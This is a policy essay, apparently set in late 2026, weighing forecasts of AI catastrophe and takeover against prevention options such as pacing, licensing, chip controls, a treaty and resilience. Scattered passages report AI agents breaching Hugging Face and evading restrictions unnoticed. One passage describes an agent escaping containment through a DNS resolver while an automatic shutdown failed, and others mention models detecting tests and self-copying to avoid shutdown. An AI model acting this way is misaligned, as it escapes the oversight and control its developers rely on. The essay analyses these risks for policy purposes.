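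They recommend resilience, particularly for catastrophic risks. The history of internet security partly supports them, since the internet grew enormously even though defenders stayed behind attackers. But that reactive period has lasted 38 years and is not over. If hacking is a fair guide, "decades" is a reasonable estimate for AI's reactive period, as long as people can still control AI.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

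In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", as quoted by Sabin (2026) in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines under common control. The forecast can be checked in September 2027, when the 12 months end. Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would make it a catastrophe by the Delphi study's definition and a major event by LEAP's.

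Some security professionals think a swarm of agents could already do great damage. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. The NotPetya attack, which began with a single software update, shows how that could happen.

Most of the criticism concerns the words "entire internet". Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify pointed out that the internet runs on many different networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover hard to picture, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Ciaran Martin similarly complained about missing details. Amodei also seems to have extrapolated from the agents that breached Hugging Face, and OpenAI had been running those agents in a test with their safety classifiers switched off.

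A more specific objection is that AI agents cost more to run. An ordinary botnet runs on its victims' devices for almost nothing, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model and the computing power to run it. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, noted that the provider of a commercial model can watch the activity and cut it off, while attackers with an open model have to pay for the computing themselves. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Falling prices and resold access to closed models, which the NCSC has already seen, weaken these constraints somewhat.

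Matt Tait's objection is about agents acting without human help. Johnson reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, told CBS News that nobody could unplug a deployed frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Tait replied that there was "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models doing this, because of the hardware they need. That is a good answer to Coxon, but it does not address the risk of a gang or government deliberately running an open model on rented servers.

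The critics have the stronger argument about the literal forecast, because it lacks a mechanism. A less dramatic version, in which agents spread through a few common products and cause $100 billion in losses, is harder to dismiss. Even that would not end the reactive period, because engineers could still rebuild the systems and fix the vulnerabilities, as they did after earlier attacks, though at much greater expense.

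### Christiano's three years

Paul Christiano worries that AI could cause a harm nobody could repair. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover.

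Christiano's estimates depend on what developers and governments do. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip". In an interview a week later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead without precautions that slow them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

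Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that recent results had changed Christiano's view. He pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. In 2022 he had answered Yudkowsky partly by arguing that researchers could learn from failures in weaker systems. Learning from failures takes time, and he now thinks there may be very little left.

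According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance in the spring that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical tasks in every occupation with such tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median date gives about a 40% chance by 2050.

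A takeover also differs from LEAP's catastrophe because it might not kill a tenth of humanity, but this explains only part of the gap. If only one takeover in ten killed that many people, Christiano's 50% estimate would imply a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by late 2029, whereas LEAP's experts gave 1% by 2030 even in their rapid scenario.

The panel answered before the Hugging Face breach and the autumn's mathematical results, so its forecasts may be out of date. Christiano, however, is one person, chosen by the organisers of a lecture series about AI risk, and his record of insight into how to train models doesn't show that he can forecast catastrophes. His estimate is evidence that a well-informed person considers a very short timeline realistic, but it doesn't show what most experts think.

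### Which assumptions separate decades from a few years

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Christiano mainly about whether AI must spread through society before it can do the worst harm. They think it must, and that this gives people time to respond. Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of controlling it. The speed of AI progress is less central to the disagreement, since Narayanan and Kapoor write that their forecast would hold even if capabilities advanced rapidly.

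Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Christiano about how hard control is. They think people can control advanced AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this doesn't look particularly difficult. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The incidents of 2026 give some support to each view. OpenAI could still shut down its research model, but by then its agents had repeatedly got around restrictions and the company had failed to notice what they were doing.

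Averaging the two forecasts would be a mistake. Neither side predicts the result, ten years, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A planner would do better to watch for evidence that only one side expects.

| What to watch by the end of 2028 | Would favour decades | Would favour a few years |
|---|---|---|
| **Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2028** | About $35 billion or less | $50 billion or more |
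| **Swarms of agents on the internet** | Attacks that defenders stop within days | An attack that persists for weeks despite a coordinated response |
| **Agents in properly secured test environments** | Escapes become rare | Escapes continue, or an agent survives an attempt to switch it off |
| **High-stakes uses such as medicine** | Adoption still takes years of trials | Institutions hand over whole functions within months |
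| **AI research** | Experiments and human decisions still set the pace | AI systems do most of the work and each generation arrives faster |
| **Forecasting world events** | Expert teams with simple tools keep up with AI | AI clearly beats them |

The last row covers Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. In mid-2025 a team of professional forecasters led a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question. In the summer of 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A clear AI lead would undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people with tools are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, but not their argument about slow adoption.

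Another benchmark record should not change anyone's mind, because both views allow for fast technical progress. The first major cyber disaster would also be consistent with both views, unless it showed that people could no longer respond.

Years without an AI takeover are also weaker evidence of safety than they will seem. Suppose someone in late 2026 thinks the three-year risk of takeover is equally likely to be 50%, as in Christiano's full-speed case, or 1%. If no takeover has happened by late 2029, the probability they assign to the higher figure should fall only from 50% to about 34%. It should fall less if companies or governments have slowed development in the meantime, because the higher figure assumes that they would not.

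## What prevention would require

Christiano's forecast of even odds assumes that development continues as fast as possible, so it depends partly on whether anyone can slow development. Some proposals would slow the leading AI companies. Others would limit who can obtain chips or models, or stop work on superintelligence altogether. All of them require companies or governments to act against their short-term interests, and someone else to verify that they do.

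### Amodei's plan for slowing development

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that the breach of Hugging Face persuaded him that a more capable swarm with similar behavior could do catastrophic damage. He proposes "pacing", in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

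He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. The benefit depends on how people use the time, since a company could also use it to prepare a bigger training run.

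The September plan has three steps. In the first, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed itself only to this step. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

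In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation and announced some voluntary measures. Parekh (2026) gives the details of both in *AI*.

| | What Anthropic is doing voluntarily | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | Publishing risk reports | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally |
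| **Testing** | Holding back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or further training |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Working with them since the autumn | The same access at every frontier company |
| **Speed limit on self-improvement** | A 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help make later ones more capable | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
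| **Pacing** | Delaying the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January | No training or deployment beyond set capability levels without matching safeguards |

(Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.)

Amodei describes the newer voluntary measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them. They do take staff and time, however. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests investors were not alarmed.

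#### How the speed limit would work

A waiting period does little while each generation of models takes many months to build, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. It matters more if the cycle speeds up. Suppose that every new model needed help from the one before it. The greatest possible number of generations in a year would then be

365 / length of the wait in days

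A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six. The limit would therefore be most restrictive in the situation that worries Amodei most.

A company could get around the wait by making a series of small improvements, none of which counted as a significantly more capable model. The wait also wouldn't apply to safety and security work, and the same experiment can often serve both safety and capability. An outsider would need to see which projects were using the model and judge what they were for.

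That is a job for embedded evaluators, whose independence then matters. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic's June proposals for federal law partly address this. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, each developer would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Developers would also have to report serious security incidents within 15 days. That deadline would shorten delays like the one over the Medicare portal, provided the developer knew what its agents had done.

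In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A leading company benefits from rules that keep every company in its current position. This gives outsiders a reason to examine the rules closely, though it doesn't make the rules wrong. Amodei answers in part that the law should bind Anthropic too.

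### What OpenAI's pauses covered

OpenAI paused work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Both pauses were narrower than the halt to training that news reports often described.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the pause applied to the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had nevertheless launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September,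 according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Altman had said in August that the pause would affect later releases more than imminent ones.

The September pause was broader but shorter. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access used a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, to send questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved and planned to train a new one from scratch. Other work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

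OpenAI's monitoring had improved a good deal since the summer. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first escape OpenAI had disclosed since it strengthened its sandboxes in August. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered, so a company that skips it can train or test more for the same money.

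The pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work within days. It is harder to tell what they achieved. Commenters on OpenAI's August announcement asked how anyone outside the company could confirm that the repairs were adequate, or know whether it had paused for safety or because a training run had gone badly. OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and decided that it had met them.

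In late November OpenAI announced a further delay to its next flagship model, similar to Anthropic's delay. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also want companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The heads of two leading developers so support much the same rule, but a joint promise to follow it could be illegal.

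### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An AI company can legally decide on its own to train more slowly, even after noticing that a rival has done so. But if companies promise each other to slow down, a court could treat the promise as a cartel's agreement to limit output.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against its members bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court ruled that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a group of competitors could not replace that choice with its own view of public safety.

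At a staff meeting in September, Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers would have to prove an agreement existed, and public statements of support may not be enough. But even a weak case can make company lawyers reluctant to let staff discuss a joint schedule.

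Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies predict what the government will do, but it would not stop customers from suing, as they did in September.

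A statute would largely avoid the difficulty, because the companies would not need to agree on anything if Congress ordered every frontier developer to wait 60 days. They can also lobby for such a law together, because the courts protect joint petitions to the government. Legislation is therefore legally safer and more enforceable, but Congress has passed little so far. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that this could change after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, although President Trump could still veto a bill.

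Even a willing Congress would have to build some institutions first. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a similar blueprint from OpenAI, called it a list of obligations that "is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Amodei's proposal has the same difficulty, because it depends on trusted tests for capability thresholds and an agency that can license auditors.

### Competition with China

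An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese companies kept going, a six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of that lead, and the extra year or two he hopes for would use up all of it.

He therefore wants the United States to seek agreement with China while keeping its chip export controls, which are meant to preserve the lead that pacing would use up. These aims are in tension because China may see a request for restraint from a country that denies it chips as an attempt to lock in American dominance, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. The two governments have begun with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which can prevent misunderstandings but can't confirm that either side has slowed down.

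Slowing only the leaders could also shorten the adaptation buffer. Suppose an American company plans to release a model, and a Chinese company is on course to release an open-weight model that matches it five months later. If the American company delays by six weeks and the Chinese company does not, defenders have about three and a half months between the two releases. If the Chinese company depends on copying the American model's outputs, its release is delayed too, and the buffer stays at five months. Nobody outside these companies knows which case is closer to the truth.

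### Licensing, chip controls and limits on open weights

Access restrictions can apply to developers, chips or finished models. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws and chip export controls were "not enough", though for years they had seemed the most anyone could get.

#### Licensing developers and models

Under a licensing system, a company must satisfy an authority before it trains or releases a model above some threshold. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing for dangers from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Testers with the power to block a model would in effect be issuing licences. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and descriptions of their models' abilities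 and risks. A company that complies with these disclosure laws can still release its model.

An agency would have to verify what a model can do and how it will behave. Testers can miss a capability that somebody later draws out with a better technique. Behaviour is even harder to verify, because some models can now detect when they are being tested. Applying for a licence would also take time and money, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones, and licensing would give officials power over what people may publish.

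The threshold is the main weakness. A fixed threshold covers more and more developers as training gets cheaper, but if it rises with the frontier, the rules no longer cover models with last year's dangerous capabilities.

#### Controlling chips

Chip controls apply earlier in the supply chain, where only a few companies can make advanced chips or the equipment to produce them. The American government can limit exports if allies that supply the equipment cooperate, but it has to know where the chips go and who uses them.

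For several years Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented chips abroad entirely.

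A delay of that length would help defenders considerably, since Moonshot's latest model matched a closed one on simulated attacks after about four months. Securing it would reduce sales for American chipmakers and foreign data centres, and give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Smuggling, more efficient training and distillation could shorten the delay. The controls also don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

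#### Limiting the release of weights

A government could ban developers from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of dangerous capability, or make them wait until defenders had fixed the main vulnerabilities. Publication is easy to observe, so violations would rarely go unnoticed, but by the time one was noticed, the copies could not be recalled.

Every country with a capable developer would have to take part, above all China, where the best open-weight models come from. Suppose that ten developers could each publish an equivalent model, and that each had an independent 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten would is

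0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

With three such developers, it would be about 73%. Restrictions on weights are therefore most promising soon after a capability appears, while few developers have it. But they also deprive defenders of useful models. Hugging Face used an open-weight model against the agents that broke into its systems, and outside researchers rely on such models because they can study and change them freely.

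### Suleyman's ten steps

Suleyman expects each single measure to fail sometimes, so the final chapter of *The Coming Wave* proposes ten layered steps, starting with the technology and moving outwards to society. He wants a huge programme of technical safety research, audits of AI systems, and the use of chokepoints such as advanced chips to gain time. Critics should help to build the technology, and companies should pursue safety as well as profit. Governments should license developers, learn enough about AI to regulate it, and make treaties. He also calls for a culture in which developers admit failures, and for popular movements that demand change. The tenth step is to make the other nine work together, along what he calls a narrow path between catastrophe and an oppressive state.

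Layers of prevention help most when they fail for different reasons, but audits with legal force, chip controls, licensing and treaties all need governments that are willing and able to act. A government that gives in to industry, or fears falling behind a rival, may weaken all four at once. Research, a culture of disclosure and popular movements depend less on governments, which is part of why they are useful.

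Suleyman's list also has no order of priority, so it is hard to say when it has failed. Companies and governments have already started on most of the steps in some form, but GLM-5.3 is still on thousands of computers. The burden is also spread out, so nobody has to make one enormous sacrifice. This makes the programme easier to begin but also easier to leave half finished.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

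The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, regards all of this as inadequate. If the first failure to control a superintelligence would be fatal, slowing development only postpones the disaster unless researchers learn how to control one in the meantime. MIRI researchers wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the proposal that cites the Asilomar conference as a precedent.

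A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about three times as many as GPT-3 took and far fewer than any frontier model of 2026 took. People could keep using existing AI systems that were safe. Anyone who owned more than about 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors monitor.

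The limits on training and on chips support each other. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen hidden chips would then need

10²⁴ / (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years to reach the forbidden amount. Inspectors would not have to find every chip, only collections large enough to matter.

If training methods became ten times more efficient, the same 16 chips could do equivalent work in about six months. The proposal would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes hidden training easier. Such a ban is much harder to verify, because a few people can develop an algorithm on ordinary computers and carry it across a border in their heads.

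Enforcing a halt could do great harm. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares accept that governments may have to destroy an illegal data centre by force as a last resort. The wars over Iran's nuclear programme suggest how much damage such enforcement can do, and a strike on a nuclear-armed state would be far more dangerous. A halt would also delay medical and economic benefits that more capable AI might have brought. Whether preventing catastrophe justifies these harms depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is. Someone who accepts Christiano's 50% estimate will judge this very differently from someone who accepts the LEAP panel's 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030.

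Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks powerful AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. MIRI's proposed treaty would address his worry about rivals by including them, if they agreed to join and inspections were reliable. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. It may also take too long to establish, since nuclear weapons took about 30 years to come under reasonably stable rules and the treaty's strongest supporters don't think the world has that much time.

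### The case for resilience over restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions should not get most of the effort. They wrote their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view that AI will change the labour market slowly but finds its risks abnormal. Thompson thinks some of these risks surprise even the developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous.

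They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens companies for what criminals do with their products, or bypasses ordinary democratic procedures. They don't reject all such interventions. They regard voluntary evaluation before release as mild and think it could be useful because it can give defenders time. They consider chip controls a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree.

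Kapoor and Narayanan object to relying on access restrictions to keep dangerous capabilities away from the public. Such restrictions depend on a single chokepoint, the small group of developers at the frontier, which would disappear if a breakthrough made training cheap. Until then, they delay public access by a few months, because open-weight models follow closely behind. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. The two also expect later technologies to bring similar demands, until a temporary response to AI becomes a permanent power over what people may build and publish.

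Their historical examples are mixed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would initially have criminalised putting bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which applied to people who knowingly helped a crime, so in this case the government stopped partway down the slope. On the other hand, they argue that terrorism with dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance.

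Resilience divides the work among many institutions. Hospitals can pay for AI-assisted tests of their own networks, bug bounties can cover schools as well as technology companies, and DNA suppliers can screen their orders. If one of these measures fails, the others still work, and most also protect against dangers unrelated to AI.

#### Why governments have neglected it

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have not built resilience, which needs legislation, money, early warning and cooperation among many agencies. They describe the American government's record on it as underwhelming. They think extraordinary measures look attractive because a president can order a handful of AI companies to do something but cannot order thousands of schools to become secure.

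The concession weakens their case more than they admit. They compare restriction as it would probably work with resilience as it would work under a more competent government. If Congress cannot fund hospital security, it is of little practical help that hospital security would be better than a licensing system. But defenders of restriction have a similar problem, because a licensing agency also needs skilled staff and lasting political support, though in fewer places.

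Gaining "a few months" can also be worthwhile. In the illustrative biology example, where each month of exposure carried a 0.5% chance of a catastrophic release, shortening a 12-month window by three months would lower the total risk from about 5.8% to 4.4%. Their argument is strongest against governments that gain this time and don't use it.

#### Can resilience handle harm that nobody can undo?

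Recovery comes too late for irreversible harm, but screening DNA orders can stop a biological attack before anyone is hurt. Much of what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend for biology is this kind of prevention, which restricts materials and equipment instead of models. It can work against irreversible harm as long as the attacker has to take a step that defenders can see and control.

Loss of control is a harder case. An escaped AI system would still need computers, money and often human help, so secure networks and checks on payments would hinder it. These defences may be enough against systems like those of 2026, but a superintelligence could study them better than their designers did, and people might not get a chance to repair them after they failed. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote mainly about misuse, and their examples of successful resilience all involve human attackers. Their argument therefore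 gives little reason to abandon limits on developers if Christiano is right about what those developers may soon build.

### What legal experts expected

In a RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts how well 11 categories of legal tools might reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. The study ran over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts were not very hopeful about most of the tools, and they became more sceptical about feasibility over the three rounds.

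They thought incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, were the most promising measures. They thought mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may act were the least promising, and that comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

This is nearly the reverse of Amodei's programme, in which mandatory tests and the power to block models are central. The experts judged feasibility as well as desirability, so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean the measure would fail if enacted. They also answered more than a year before the Hugging Face breach and the midterm elections. Events since then have partly supported them, because most of the restraint in 2026 was voluntary. But those events also showed the limits of voluntary restraint, since OpenAI's second escape came a month after the company had announced better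 controls.

Liability could make voluntary standards more effective, since a company that ignores them risks losing in court. But liability works poorly for harms that are very large or hard to trace, for the reasons Shavell gave. It can also discourage disclosure, because a developer that records a danger creates evidence for anyone who later sues. Romanosky and colleagues recommend well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws. State governments or companies could introduce both without waiting for Congress.

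### Which harms each programme could prevent

Each entry below assumes the people responsible carry out the programme reasonably well. The last column lists the harms that society would still have to deal with as they arose.

| Programme | Harms it could prevent | Harms it would leave to reaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Pacing the frontier** | Escapes and loss of control caused by haste; some misuse of new models | Misuse of models already released; harms from developers outside the rules |
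| **Licensing** | Release of models whose dangers show up in tests | Dangers that tests miss; models trained or published abroad |
| **Chip controls** | Early access to the most capable models by rival states and those who depend on their open models | Attacks with existing or smaller models; copying through distillation |
| **Limits on open weights** | Cheap, unmonitored misuse in the first months of a new capability | Misuse after any developer publishes; abuse of resold access to closed models |
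| **Suleyman's ten steps** | Some of nearly every kind of harm, if the layers fail independently | Whatever gets through when governments fail to act |
| **Treaty against superintelligence** | Takeover by a system more capable than any that now exists | Fraud, hacking, job loss and other harms from present systems |
| **Resilience** | Attacks that must pass through a step defenders control, such as buying DNA; lasting damage from ordinary cyberattacks | Harms to organisations that never prepare; loss of control to a system that can defeat the defences |

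## What planners can prepare for a catastrophe

Any programme for preventing AI disasters would still leave some harms to manage as they arose. Planners can decide in advance who will respond to those harms and what powers and supplies the responders will have. They can do much of this without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, which is useful because experts' estimates vary widely.

### What scenarios and exercises can show

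In a scenario exercise, officials work through an invented emergency and say at each point what they would do. Suppose an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that this scenario is enough for officials to ask who would detect the copy, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it would have to make the servers' owner shut them down. If two agencies each expect the other to act, officials have found a gap without having to estimate how likely the scenario is.

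Planners can't learn how likely a catastrophe is from an exercise either, because the designers chose the event. Their choice can also distort later planning. Of the 15 national scenarios that US emergency planners used to work out what they needed, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of needs towards terrorist threats. Detail is misleading too, because it makes a scenario more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an even chance of happening given the ones before, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance.

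Preparing for the most likely scenario can also fail. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues therefore choose scenarios for their variety. They take four kinds of crisis (AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power) and vary three features of each, such as whether anyone intended the harm. For each scenario, they ask which government capabilities would help, whether officials could use them in time, and whether anything else could replace them.

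The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the team did the ratings itself, so the results are tentative. In most cases, a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared beforehand. Existing institutions could meet some of the needs in biological and cyber emergencies, but far fewer in a loss of control. Twelve of the 13 capabilities were essential in at least one loss-of-control scenario, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 95% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 54% of the time.

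### A pre-mortem of the first major attack

In a pre-mortem, planners assume that something has gone badly wrong and work back to the causes. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical attacks and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may occur.

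The researchers define a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One of them, Stephen Casper, hopes the work will help prevent such an attack or, failing that, lead to a better-informed discussion afterwards, so that it does not happen again (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*).

He expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This rules out only a well-protected closed model, so the prediction is more likely to be right than it sounds. It still gives investigators a reason to examine how the developer protected or released the model, as well as the attacker. The predictions describe how an attack would happen and are not evidence that one is near.

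Other analysts expect something less dramatic. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to hire people who understand conventional attacks and to take such attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Both views are compatible with the pre-mortem, but they affect how planners should spend their money. A police force that prepares only for an engineered virus may miss a small group using AI to plan an attack with ordinary weapons.

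### What AI companies rehearse

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are preparing for the political consequences of a disaster. They think the most likely disaster is a large cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. In their scenarios, Democrats in Congress then move quickly to shut AI down. But Congress knows little about the technology, the economy depends on data centre construction, and anyone can already download capable open-weight models.

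An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. The insiders are anonymous, and "major event" could mean many things, so their prediction is weaker evidence than the expert surveys.

The planning Curi describes is mainly educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that follow a disaster. This is reasonable preparation for a company, but it would not help a hospital without electricity. An exercise would be more useful to the public if it tested whether a developer could identify the accounts involved, preserve its records and reach the right official outside working hours.

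### Putting a price on disasters that have not happened

Insurers normally estimate risk from past losses, which does not work for a kind of disaster that has never occurred. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has yet imagined. People tend to assume that the worst event they know of is the worst that can happen. The paper proposes correcting this by imagining disasters systematically and having specialists estimate their cost.

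An agency, such as a government body, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed story about an imagined catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and leaves it in 20 New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in them before the system closes. The agency sends the story to a group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers. They estimate the probability of the event over a given period and the losses it would cause. They also follow real events and update their estimates for those. The agency combines all the estimates into a new figure for that kind of risk, publishes it with the story, and then repeats the process with another story.

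The underlying mathematics treats catastrophes as sudden jumps in losses. If λ is the average number of catastrophes of one kind in a year, and ξ is the average loss from each, then

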